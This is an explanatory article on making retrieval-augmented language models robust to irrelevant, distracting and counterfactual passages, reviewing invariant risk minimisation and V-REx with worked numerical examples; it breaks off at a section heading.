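# Invariant risk minimisation and adversarial losses against misleading retrieved passages, and whether their benefit lasts in stronger models

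## What goes wrong when a language model is given a bad passage?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives passages fetched from a text collection before it answers a question. The passages can supply facts that were missing from the model's training data or have changed since. They can also be irrelevant, incomplete or false, and the model may follow them anyway. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the training objective. Objectives related to invariant risk minimisation push the model to perform equally well whatever is retrieved. Adversarial losses concentrate training on the retrieval condition that the model currently handles worst. A simpler alternative is to keep the ordinary loss and add some bad passages to the training data.

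### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network called the retriever turned each chunk and the incoming question into vectors, then returned the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's. A second network, the generator, used the question and the retrieved text to produce an answer. Such a system has two memories: the text index, which its owners can replace without retraining anything, and whatever the generator's weights hold from training.

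A typical recent set-up is simpler. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, paste the five top-ranked passages into the prompt, put the question after them, and let the model write a short answer. For a question q, a set of passages D and an answer a made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the model with weights θ assigns the answer the probability

P(a | q, D) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁, q, D; θ)

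The model conditions every token of the answer on D, and the formula does not distinguish good passages from bad ones. Any such distinction has to come from the learned weights.

### One question, four prompts

In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish golden passages, which contain the correct answer, from three kinds of bad passage. A question from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate all four kinds: when did the Japanese animated series *One Piece* first air on Cartoon Network? The reference answer is April 2005.

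- With a golden passage, the prompt holds an encyclopedia paragraph on the series' American distribution, which mentions its arrival on the channel in April 2005. The model should read off the date.
- For an irrelevant passage, Fang and colleagues draw at random from the passages that the retriever returned for other questions. The prompt might then hold a paragraph on the history of the car airbag. The model should disregard it, give the date from memory if it can, and otherwise abstain.
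- A hard negative looks relevant but lacks the answer. Here it is another paragraph about *One Piece*, according to which a later dub by the company Funimation reached Cartoon Network on September 29, 2007. The right behaviour is the same as with the airbag paragraph. It is harder to achieve, because the series, the channel and the presence of a date all match the question.
- A counterfactual passage is on topic and states a wrong answer. Changing "April 2005" to "April 2009" in the golden paragraph would make one. The model should not give 2009.

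The hard negative in this example can mislead a model even with the golden passage beside it. When Amiraz and colleagues gave both to Llama-3.2-3B, it answered with the 2007 date. When they replaced the hard negative with a paragraph about the series' Asian broadcasters, the model answered correctly. They also measure how distracting a passage is on its own by instructing a model to abstain if the passage lacks the answer, then taking the probability that it fails to abstain. The Funimation paragraph scored the maximum of 1.0 on all seven models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. They picked it as an illustration, and most passages are less distracting.

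Some passages fall between these kinds. Another of their questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. They had a language model write a passage that mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, another 3-billion-parameter model, was also given the golden passage but still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Because the misleading passage identifies the wrong answer as wrong, a careful reader would learn from it. The model's error looks more like copying a film title that appears near relevant words than accepting a false claim.

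Counterfactual passages are harder to evaluate because researchers disagree about the correct response to them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made theirs by swapping names, so that a passage on the First World War has the United States declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They counted "Taiwan" as the right answer because they worried about models repeating old facts from memory when the text has changed. Fang and colleagues keep the original answer as the target and place a golden passage next to the altered one, so the model must choose between two conflicting texts. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, puts the altered passage among four hard negatives with no golden passage and accepts only abstention, so even a correct answer from memory counts as a failure.

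A model that always trusts the text would therefore do very well by Longpre and colleagues' standard and very badly by Setiawan's. The passages also differ in how natural they are. Setiawan checked 200 name swaps and found that 13% were broken, for instance because the new name was of the wrong category. Instead of swapping names, *NOVA* (2026) has a language model write whole passages that contradict the reference answer but stay close to the question.

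### When no passage holds the answer

Sometimes a retriever finds no good passages, and the prompt contains only bad ones. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal model as one that answers correctly if the passages and its own memory together are enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information.

A model can sometimes answer from memory when the retrieved passages lack the answer. In such cases, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% of Natural Questions right, where a system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested gave correct answers 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Often the model could answer without retrieval. Some questions were yes-or-no, where a guess has an even chance. In other cases the passage supplied one fact needed for a multi-step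 answer and the model recalled the next. Disregarding every passage that lacks the answer is therefore too strict a rule, since an incomplete passage can still help. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) addresses questions whose passages cover only some of their parts, where the model should answer those parts and abstain on the rest.

Retrieval seems to do harm by making models abstain less often. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of the drop is welcome, because the passages made some questions answerable. But when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

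Setiawan's experiment tested three models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on the same questions with missing evidence and with misleading evidence. The prompt instructed the models to abstain if the passages held too little information. When given five hard negatives and no golden passage, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When a counterfactual passage replaced one of the hard negatives, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and question sets. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

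The near-perfect abstention on hard negatives may be partly due to the format, which forced an explicit choice between "answer" and "abstain". Amiraz and colleagues also instructed their models to abstain, yet the models still answered in response to many retrieved passages. But the format was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain such a large jump under counterfactual passages. An instruction to abstain when information is lacking only tests whether a passage is sufficient, and under Joren and colleagues' definition, a passage that supports a plausible but wrong answer is sufficient. A model can resist a hard negative by noticing that information is missing, but to resist a counterfactual passage it has to notice that the information is false, which requires its own memory or a second text to compare with. Training a model in one of these skills therefore doesn't necessarily teach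 it the other.

### How ordinary training can teach a shortcut

Fine-tuning a model on many questions with retrieved passages and correct answers may teach it to use the passages. Whether this works depends on which passages the training data includes.

For one training example, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the reference answer. An environment is a subset of the training data gathered under one condition, here one kind of retrieval result, such as "golden passage present" or "hard negatives only". The risk Rₑ(θ) is the model's average loss in environment e. Standard fine-tuning, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all the examples together. If environment e supplies nₑ of the n examples, that average is

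Σₑ (nₑ / n) Rₑ(θ)

Each environment counts in proportion to its size, so a rare one hardly matters.

Suppose a model can learn one of two habits, with losses invented here for illustration. It can copy the likeliest-looking phrase from the top passage, with a loss of 0.1 when that passage is golden and 3.0 when it is not. Or it can first check whether the passage answers the question and fall back on memory if it doesn't. Checking sometimes rejects a good passage, so its loss is 0.2 on golden passages, but only 1.5 on the others. If 95% of the training passages are golden, the average loss is 0.245 for copying and 0.265 for checking, so training favours copying. If 80% are golden, the averages are 0.68 and 0.46, so training favours checking. The two averages are equal when about 94% of the passages are golden.

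Changing the mixture of passages reversed the outcome in this calculation, even though the loss function stayed the same. When copying does better than checking, it is only because checking makes the model perform worse on golden passages. Checking would not have this drawback for a model that could tell the passages apart without error.

There is evidence that real systems copy in this way. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that takes in up to 100 passages at once. On Natural Questions, those passages contained the correct answer 89% of the time. When they didn't, the model still copied its answer from them 83% of the time, which guaranteed a wrong answer.

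They also trained versions of the model on different numbers of passages per question, then tested them on a single passage in which they had swapped the answer for another name. They measured how often each version gave the original answer, as a share of the cases where it gave either the original or the substitute. When the model was trained on one passage per question, the passage held the answer 48.5% of the time, and the share was 14.1%. When it was trained on 100 passages, they held the answer 88.7% of the time, and the share was 1.5%. This fits the shortcut account, in which a model relies less on memory when its training passages are more reliable. But the number of passages rose together with their reliability, so the test can't separate the two effects.

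Amiraz and colleagues found more mixed results when they fine-tuned two models on 800 questions with ordinary retrieved passages, then tested them on prompts in which no passage held the answer. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B fell on three of four question sets, though by less than two points each time. Llama-3.1-8B improved on all four, by 8 to 17 points. Perhaps fine-tuning also taught the larger model to answer from memory where it had previously declined to answer. Either way, standard fine-tuning can teach the shortcut but doesn't always do so. When they kept the same loss but trained on deliberately distracting passages, the smaller model's accuracy on TriviaQA prompts in which no passage held the answer rose from 36.9% to 54.1%.

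Retrieved context can be spurious in the statistical sense. A spurious correlation holds in the data at hand but has no dependable connection with the thing being predicted. In training, a phrase of the right type in the top passage tends to be the correct answer because the retriever usually succeeds. This association fades with a weaker retriever or a poorer text collection. Spurious context is then any retrieved text, or any feature of it, that changes the model's answer without being evidence for the right one. This definition fits hard negatives better than counterfactual passages, which offer what would normally be good evidence, except that it is false.

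### Scores and question sets

Nearly all the comparisons between training methods use two scores, exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer).

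Neither exact match nor F1 measures only correctness. In the *One Piece* example with the harmless second passage, Llama-3.2-3B correctly wrote "One Piece initially aired on Cartoon Network's Toonami block in April 2005". Its exact match is 0 and its F1 is only 0.29, because just two of its twelve words are in the reference. The wrong answer "April 2009" would get an F1 of 0.5. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in two or three words, so some of its gain over an untrained model comes from format. Amiraz and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting any answer that contains the reference. Abstentions usually score zero, the same as wrong answers, so readers can't tell from exact-match scores whether a model was fooled or was being careful.

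Four question sets recur in this research. Natural Questions contains queries people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. TriviaQA collects questions written by trivia enthusiasts. WebQuestions takes its questions from Google's search suggestions and answers from the database Freebase. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The sets differ greatly in size. Ding and colleagues evaluate on 8,757 questions from Natural Questions but only 278 from WebQuestions, so a WebQuestions score near 50% has a standard error of about three points.

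Ding and colleagues ask whether elaborate robust training is still worthwhile now that models are stronger. This question has two parts. The first is whether changing the loss makes a model harder to mislead when the training mixture of good and bad passages stays the same. The second is whether any advantage lasts as models grow larger or newer generations replace older ones, for both hard negatives and counterfactual passages.

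## What does invariant risk minimisation ask of a model, and has it worked on text?

A shortcut such as copying the most likely phrase from the top passage works well under some conditions and badly under others. Standard fine-tuning averages the loss over all conditions, which hides this difference. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the conditions separate during training and uses the difference to distinguish shortcuts from reliable clues.

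*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with pictures of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can learn to label pictures by their landscape and then fail on a cow on a beach. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies, while the animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both countries. Researchers usually pool and shuffle such pictures before training, which removes the information about which link varied.

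### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into two parts. The first, Φ, turns an input into a representation, which is a list of numbers. The second, the classifier w, turns the representation into a prediction. Together they form the predictor w∘Φ, and Rₑ(w∘Φ) is its risk in environment e. IRM is then a problem on two levels:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

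subject to: for every training environment e, w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄

The first line is close to standard fine-tuning, except that each environment counts equally whatever its size. The constraint is new. Suppose a separate team in each country received the same representation and fitted the best classifier for its own pictures. If Φ records the background colour, the team with 90% grass will put more weight on it than the team with 80%, so no single w can be best for both. The teams can agree if Φ leaves the background out. For common loss functions, agreement means that a given value of the representation goes with the same average label in every environment where that value occurs. An empty representation would also let the teams agree, but the first line excludes it because its loss is high.

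The idea can be applied to language models with little change. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) proposed using the main body of the network as Φ and the language-modelling heads as w. These heads are the final layers, which score possible words.

Solving the two-level problem directly is impractical for a neural network, since every check of the constraint means training a classifier to completion in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. An obvious candidate is the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier, but it behaves badly. As Φ's weight on the background shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates by growing without limit, so the penalty rises as the model approaches the right answer. They used the slope of the risk instead, because the slope with respect to w is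 zero wherever w is a minimiser. This left a loophole: repeatedly halving Φ and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged while the penalty falls towards zero. They closed it by fixing w at the number 1 and letting Φ produce the finished prediction. The result is called IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ( dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ] over Φ

In this version, w is an untrained dummy multiplier. The derivative measures how fast the risk in environment e would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up slightly. It is positive if the model is too confident in that environment and negative if it is not confident enough. λ sets how heavily the objective penalises either error. At λ = 0, only the sum of the risks remains.

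### A shortcut that is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another

In this invented example, a classifier has to sort film plots by genre. Half are thrillers and half are romances, and someone has added the word "pine" or "ash" to each. The added word indicates the right genre for 70% of the plots in one of two environments and 90% in the other. The plot itself contains a clue that is right 75% of the time in both.

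A predictor that uses one clue outputs log-odds a in favour of the genre the clue points to, which correspond to a confidence of σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). If the clue is right with probability p, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is a·(σ(a) − p). The planted word is right 80% of the time on average across the two environments, so standard training on that word alone gives a confidence of 0.8, or log-odds of 1.39. The derivative is then 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = +0.139 in the first environment and 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139 in the second. For the plot clue, the best confidence is 0.75 in both environments, so both derivatives are zero there.

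| Predictor | Risk at 70% | Risk at 90% | Sum of risks | IRMv1 penalty (before λ) | Variance of risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted word only | 0.639 | 0.362 | 1.001 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Plot clue only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |

A predictor that uses only the planted word has a lower sum of risks than one that uses the plot clue. Under IRMv1, the plot clue scores better once λ exceeds about 3.2.

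A real model can use both clues. Standard training would give the planted word a weight of 1.39 and the plot clue 1.10, so the model would follow the word whenever the two disagreed. It would be right 80% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time if the word later pointed to the right genre in only 10% of plots. A model that used only the plot clue would be right 75% of the time in both cases. IRMv1 with a moderate λ reduces the weight on the planted word, but the weight disappears only in the limit of a very large λ.

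Arjovsky and colleagues created much the same situation with images of handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below five, and a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model given only greyscale images got 73.0% in the test, where the flipped labels limited it to 75%.

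### Equal risks instead of a shared classifier

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replaced the requirement of a shared classifier with a simpler one, that the risk be equal in every training environment. They started from worst-case training, which minimises the risk on the worst mixture of the training environments. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the separate risks, so the mixture with the highest risk is the single environment with the highest risk. In the film example, mixtures only cover cases where the planted word is right between 70% and 90% of the time.

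Krueger and colleagues then allowed negative weights. Counting the 70% environment twice and subtracting the 90% environment once gives an imaginary environment in which the word is right 2 × 70 − 90 = 50% of the time. The word-only predictor's risk there is 2 × 0.639 − 0.362 = 0.916, while the plot-only predictor stays at 0.562. For m environments, if no weight may fall below −k, the worst combination has the risk

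(1 + mk) · maxₑ Rₑ − k · Σₑ Rₑ

As k grows, any difference between the risks becomes more expensive, and in the limit the model has to make them equal. Krueger and colleagues found that a smoother penalty with the same aim was simpler, more stable and more effective. This is V-REx:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β · Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ))

The variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of risks, and β sets its weight in the objective. In the film example, the plot-only predictor has a lower V-REx objective than the word-only one once β exceeds about 6.4. Its risk in the 90% environment is higher, 0.562 against 0.362, so V-REx can raise the loss where the model was doing best. On the coloured digits, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test, slightly above IRM. Its lead was clearer in versions where the mix of classes, digits or shades also changed between environments.

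A shared optimal classifier and equal risks are different requirements, and a model can meet one without the other when some environments contain more unavoidable error than others. Suppose Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus further noise. X₁ has variance 1, the noise in Y has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and the noise in X₂ has variance 3 in both. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both environments, so the IRM constraint holds, but the mean squared errors are 1 and 4. Using X₂ itself as the prediction gives an error of 3 in both. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for X₂ than for X₁ once β exceeds about 0.45, although X₂ has the higher average error and is an effect of Y rather than its cause. Using X₂ alone violates the IRM constraint, because its best multiplier is 0.4 in the first environment and 0.625 in the second.

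Krueger and colleagues derived the general version of this failure and saw it in simulations, where V-REx recovered the true weights much less accurately than IRM when the noise in Y differed between environments.

Unequal noise across environments also causes problems for IRM when the targets are class labels. If the plot clue were right 75% of the time in one environment and 95% in the other, the best log-odds would be 1.1 and 2.9, so no single classifier would be optimal in both. This matters for retrieval because questions are harder to answer without a golden passage, whatever the model has learned.

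### Theoretical objections

The film example has one shortcut and two environments. Real text contains many incidental features, and two environments may not be enough to expose them all. Suppose there are two planted words, with average strengths of 1 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 1 in the second. Each word's average strength changes between environments, but their sum is 3 in both. A representation that records only the sum will pass the IRM test, provided the random variation around those averages is also the same.

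Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this for data with some stable features and some whose relation to the label depends on the environment. If the features combine linearly and there are more training environments than unstable features, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the stable ones. If there are no more environments than unstable features, some predictor that uses unstable features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the intended one. In some cases a predictor that uses only unstable features has the lower risk. Arjovsky and colleagues also needed many environments for their linear guarantee, but in their experiments two were often enough.

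For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the unstable features wherever the training data lie and uses them everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero, and it matches the intended predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it makes the same predictions as standard training on almost every input, and it can be wrong nearly every time if the unstable features' relationship to the label reverses. They extended their results to V-REx and similar objectives. They proved that such a predictor exists and that the objective can't exclude it, but not that ordinary training would find it. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, also note that the analysis assumes unlimited data.

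Another objection is that practical versions of IRM, such as IRMv1, differ from the original formulation. Dranker and colleagues credit Kamath and colleagues (2021) with pointing this out. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned that a test with linear classifiers might give a zero penalty to a predictor that isn't invariant.

This can happen in a variation on the film example where the two genres are coded as +1 and −1, the loss is squared error, and the plot clue is right 90% of the time in both environments. A predictor that gives the plot clue a weight of 0.625 and the planted word a weight of 0.331 has an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero, because rescaling its output can't reduce the error in either environment. Its errors in the two environments are 0.37 and 0.24, while the best predictor without the planted word has an error of 0.36 in both, so no value of λ will make IRMv1 select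 the predictor without the word. If the word later becomes right only 10% of the time, the error rises to 0.76. The predicted genre still follows the plot clue in this example, so the error rises because the predictions' confidence is wrong, not because they are less accurate. An unrestricted classifier would have exposed the problem, since the same output value goes with different average labels in the two environments.

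Early results outside toy problems were also discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a suite of image-classification tests that evaluate each method on a kind of image not seen in training. Krueger and colleagues report that no method reliably beat standard training. They added V-REx on four of the datasets, choosing settings by performance on the training environments, and standard training, IRM and V-REx scored within 1.4 points of one another on each. Even on DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, they scored 52.0%, 51.8% and 52.1% respectively. The way settings are chosen matters because the penalties are sensitive to them. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits, applying the penalty too early pushed the model towards a constant answer, and applying it after the network had memorised its training data had little effect.

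### From planted words to natural shortcuts

Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis. Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts, such as that a negation in the hypothesis often goes with contradiction and high word overlap often goes with implication. Dranker and colleagues ran a series of increasingly realistic experiments. In each, they trained models on two environments in which the shortcut gave the right answer at different rates, then tested them on examples where it gave the wrong one.

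| Experiment | Standard training | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy strings, planted letter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real sentences, planted token | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Real sentences, natural clues in the hypothesis | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Real sentences, natural word overlap (F1 averaged over classes) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The gain falls from 100 points to 4.3, then 2.5 and 1.4. The last two gains are about the size of the variation between training runs (IRM's standard deviation for word overlap was 3.9 points). In the experiment with natural clues in the hypothesis, IRM also scored 1.8 points lower than standard training on ordinary examples and 6 points lower on examples where the shortcut was right. On two outside test sets designed to catch models that use shortcuts, it did no better than standard training on one and worse on the other.

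The planted-token experiment helps to explain the small gains. A model trained on the original sentences, without planted tokens, was right about 90% of the time, while the token indicated the correct label in only 80% of the training examples. Standard training could therefore gain little from relying on the token. The model it produced still scored 79.2% when the token was always wrong, so IRM had much less room to improve on it than in the toy experiment.

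Even the experiments with natural shortcuts used artificial environments. To study clues in the hypothesis, Dranker and colleagues trained a model on the hypothesis alone, split the examples by whether that model predicted the label correctly, and built environments by mixing the two groups in ratios of 70 to 30 and 90 to 10. This method requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They report that Dranker and colleagues saw limited benefits when they treated a dataset's natural genres as environments, and better results when the environments differed in a known shortcut. They also report that Peyrard and colleagues similarly saw clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than across large, varied text collections.

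Grunenwald and colleagues' own results are much more favourable. They used three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots) and three ways for a shortcut to arise:

- The label determines which neutral word they plant in the text.
- A hidden common cause influences both the label and the planted word.
- They select examples so that an existing feature goes with the label. For film plots, they kept mostly long romances and short thrillers.

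In the first and third cases, the shortcut was right for 70% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. The test reversed all the shortcuts. IRM beat standard training on this test in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data that resembled the training set. The largest gain was on film plots with planted words, where accuracy on reversed shortcuts rose from 14.7% to 72.8%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell by 2.2 points.

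Grunenwald and colleagues obtained these gains by freezing DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, and training only a linear layer on top of it. This isolates the effect of the loss but doesn't test fine-tuning of the full network, which has far more ways to satisfy the penalty without dropping the shortcut. They also chose λ by comparing accuracy on reversed shortcuts, which is what the test measures. A developer who doesn't know how a shortcut will change can't choose λ this way.

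The results for a hidden common cause are the least reliable. In the search over λ, standard training outperformed every IRM setting on all three datasets, but in the main results IRM led by 6.9 to 45.5 points. The search averaged over several shortcut strengths, which might explain some of the difference.

They then tested a more natural shortcut using short biographies, where a model had to tell two professions apart and could use the person's gender as a cue. Gender matched the usual pattern for the profession in 99% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test set. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. They had again resampled the data to create the environments, and had flipped a quarter of the training labels so that gender could compete with professional vocabulary as a predictor.

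Their hardest test, ActorCorr, uses a cue for which the language model already has associations. In 5% of film reviews, they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman to signal a positive review or Adam Sandler to signal a negative one. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table gives accuracy over a mix of unaltered reviews, reviews with the matching name and reviews with the wrong name, followed by the average number of points lost with the wrong name compared with the unaltered review.

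| Training | Overall accuracy | Points lost to a wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73.9 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 4.9 |

At λ = 10, IRM kept its accuracy but remained fairly easy to mislead. At λ = 100, a wrong name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews and raised it by 5.1 points on positive ones, which means that the model had begun to treat Adam Sandler as a sign of a good review. The model seems almost immune on average only because these opposite effects partly cancel out. Ignoring direction, the average shift was about 10 points. The strong penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

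### What the environments have to reveal

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from how the researchers built their environments. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the shortcut equally reliable in both environments, IRM had no difference to detect and did no better than standard training. A small difference in reliability was often enough for IRM to help, and the benefit tended to grow as the difference widened. Dranker and colleagues found that IRM did better when a large share of the training set contained the shortcut. It lost its advantage on natural shortcuts when the training set was small, and some of those runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

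For IRM to help, standard training must also be likely to rely on the shortcut. On news articles with planted words and no label noise, standard training scored 80.7% on reversed shortcuts in Grunenwald and colleagues' search, compared with 73.3% for IRM at λ = 100. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels, making the genuine content less predictive, standard training fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%. The biographies fit this pattern. IRM gained 43.9 points on the five pairs of similar professions and 26.9 on the five pairs of dissimilar ones, where the text gives stronger clues. A model that can already extract most of the genuine signal therefore has less to gain from the IRM penalty.

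Results on larger language models are less encouraging. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activations that indicate a concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They trained a linear probe on the activations of models with up to 7 billion parameters, without changing the models themselves. They used IRM and V-REx as baselines for their own method, CARE, which combines a direction shared by all environments with a separate correction for each.

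In two of the three tasks, the shortcut was the environment. One task was to detect harmful prompts, and its environments were direct requests and requests disguised as role-play or hypotheticals. In training, 95% of the harmful prompts were disguised and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. The other task was to tell singular from plural subjects, with simple and complex sentences as the environments. When the test data reversed the association, ordinary logistic regression scored between 7.2% and 46.5%, depending on the task, the model and the layer. IRM ranged from 6.5 points worse to 2.8 points better, and V-REx from 0.5 points worse to 10.2 points better. Both stayed below the 50% that guessing would give. In the third task, detecting toxic statements about different social groups, both did worse than logistic regression on GPT-2 and slightly better on a 3-billion-parameter model.

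The definitions of the two penalties suggest why they helped so little in the first two tasks. A probe could recognise only whether a prompt is disguised, and predict "harmful" with 95% confidence if it is and "harmless" with 95% confidence if it isn't. Its confidence exactly matches its accuracy in both environments, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. Its risk is the same in both, so the V-REx penalty is also zero. The original IRM constraint doesn't exclude this probe either, because no value of its representation occurs in both environments. To reveal the shortcut, each environment would need to contain both direct and disguised prompts, with disguise more strongly correlated with harm in one than in the other.

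## How is the invariance objective applied to retrieved passages?

An invariance objective needs training data divided into environments, and questions with retrieved passages don't come with such a division. Ding and colleagues divide them by retrieval condition. For example, one environment has golden passages, another has the retriever's highest-ranked passages, and a third has noisy passages. They use the V-REx loss, which is the sum of the environments' risks plus β times the variance of those risks.

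Ding and colleagues take the formula from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* and name it V-REx-RAG, but they introduce it under the heading "Invariant Risk Minimization" and label its results IRM. The formula includes neither IRM's requirement that one classifier be optimal in every environment nor the gradient penalty of IRMv1, so their results are evidence about V-REx, not about the original IRM objective.

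Ding and colleagues report their learning rate and number of epochs, but no value for β. They also don't say whether the same questions appear in every environment. If the golden environment contains only questions for which the retriever found a golden passage, those questions may also be easier.

### How the penalty treats golden passages

Suppose the risks are 0.3 with golden passages, 0.9 with top-ranked passages and 1.8 with noisy ones. These numbers are invented, but the order is what one would expect. The mean is 1.0 and the variance is 0.38. Differentiating the loss with respect to each risk gives the weight that the environment's gradient receives in a training step:

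weight of environment e = 1 + (2β/3) · (Rₑ − mean risk)

| Environment | Risk | Weight at β = 0 | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden | 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 | −0.4 |
| Top-ranked | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 1.8 | 1 | 1.53 | 2.6 |

The weights always add up to 3, so β only shifts emphasis from the easier environments to the harder ones. At β = 1, the model still learns from golden passages, but about a third as much as from noisy ones. The golden weight reaches zero at β ≈ 2.14. Above that value it is negative, so the golden term pushes the model to do worse on golden passages.

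If the other two risks stay fixed, the loss at β = 3 is lowest when the golden risk rises from 0.3 to 0.6. That rise would lower the typical probability of each correct token from 74% to 55%. The model may still give the same answers with less confidence, in which case the exact-match score won't change.

The golden risk can fall even when its weight is negative, because all the environments share the same model parameters and a step that helps with noisy passages may also help with golden ones. If the three gradients have the same length and each pair has cosine similarity c, the golden risk at β = 3 changes in proportion to 0.4 − 3.4c. It rises only if c is below about 0.12, which means the gradients point in nearly unrelated directions.

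Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, derived the same weights for a version of V-REx that averages the risks instead of summing them. Their penalty strength λ equals β/3 with three environments, so the golden weight in the example changes sign at λ ≈ 0.71. They report that the better-performing models usually need λ above 100. At λ = 100, any environment whose risk is more than 0.005 below the mean has a negative weight, which would include the top-ranked passages in the example.

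Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, also point out that V-REx weights can be negative. They contrast V-REx with GroupDRO, a form of worst-case training whose weights are never negative. GroupDRO can give little or no weight to an easy environment, but it never rewards a higher loss there.

Raising the loss in an easy environment is sometimes right. On the coloured digits, for instance, the low training loss came from colour, which Krueger and colleagues wanted the model to ignore. Qiao and Low describe the negative weights as a kind of "unlearning" and suggest they also remove memorised examples. But a low loss on golden passages can also mean the model has found the answer in the text, and V-REx can't distinguish this from a shortcut.

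The value of β is also hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on the coloured digits, including V-REx and IRMv1. When training started from random weights, every method failed at all five penalty strengths. Standard training beforehand helped, but too much of it could lower accuracy by over 20 points. They then started six of the methods, including V-REx, from a network that already relied on shape alone. Even at the largest penalty strength, training made the network rely on colour again. A pretrained language model doesn't start from random weights, so it may avoid the first problem, but the second could still arise. Without knowing β and the training schedule, it is hard to tell how much invariance Ding and colleagues' loss enforced.

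### When equal risk is out of reach

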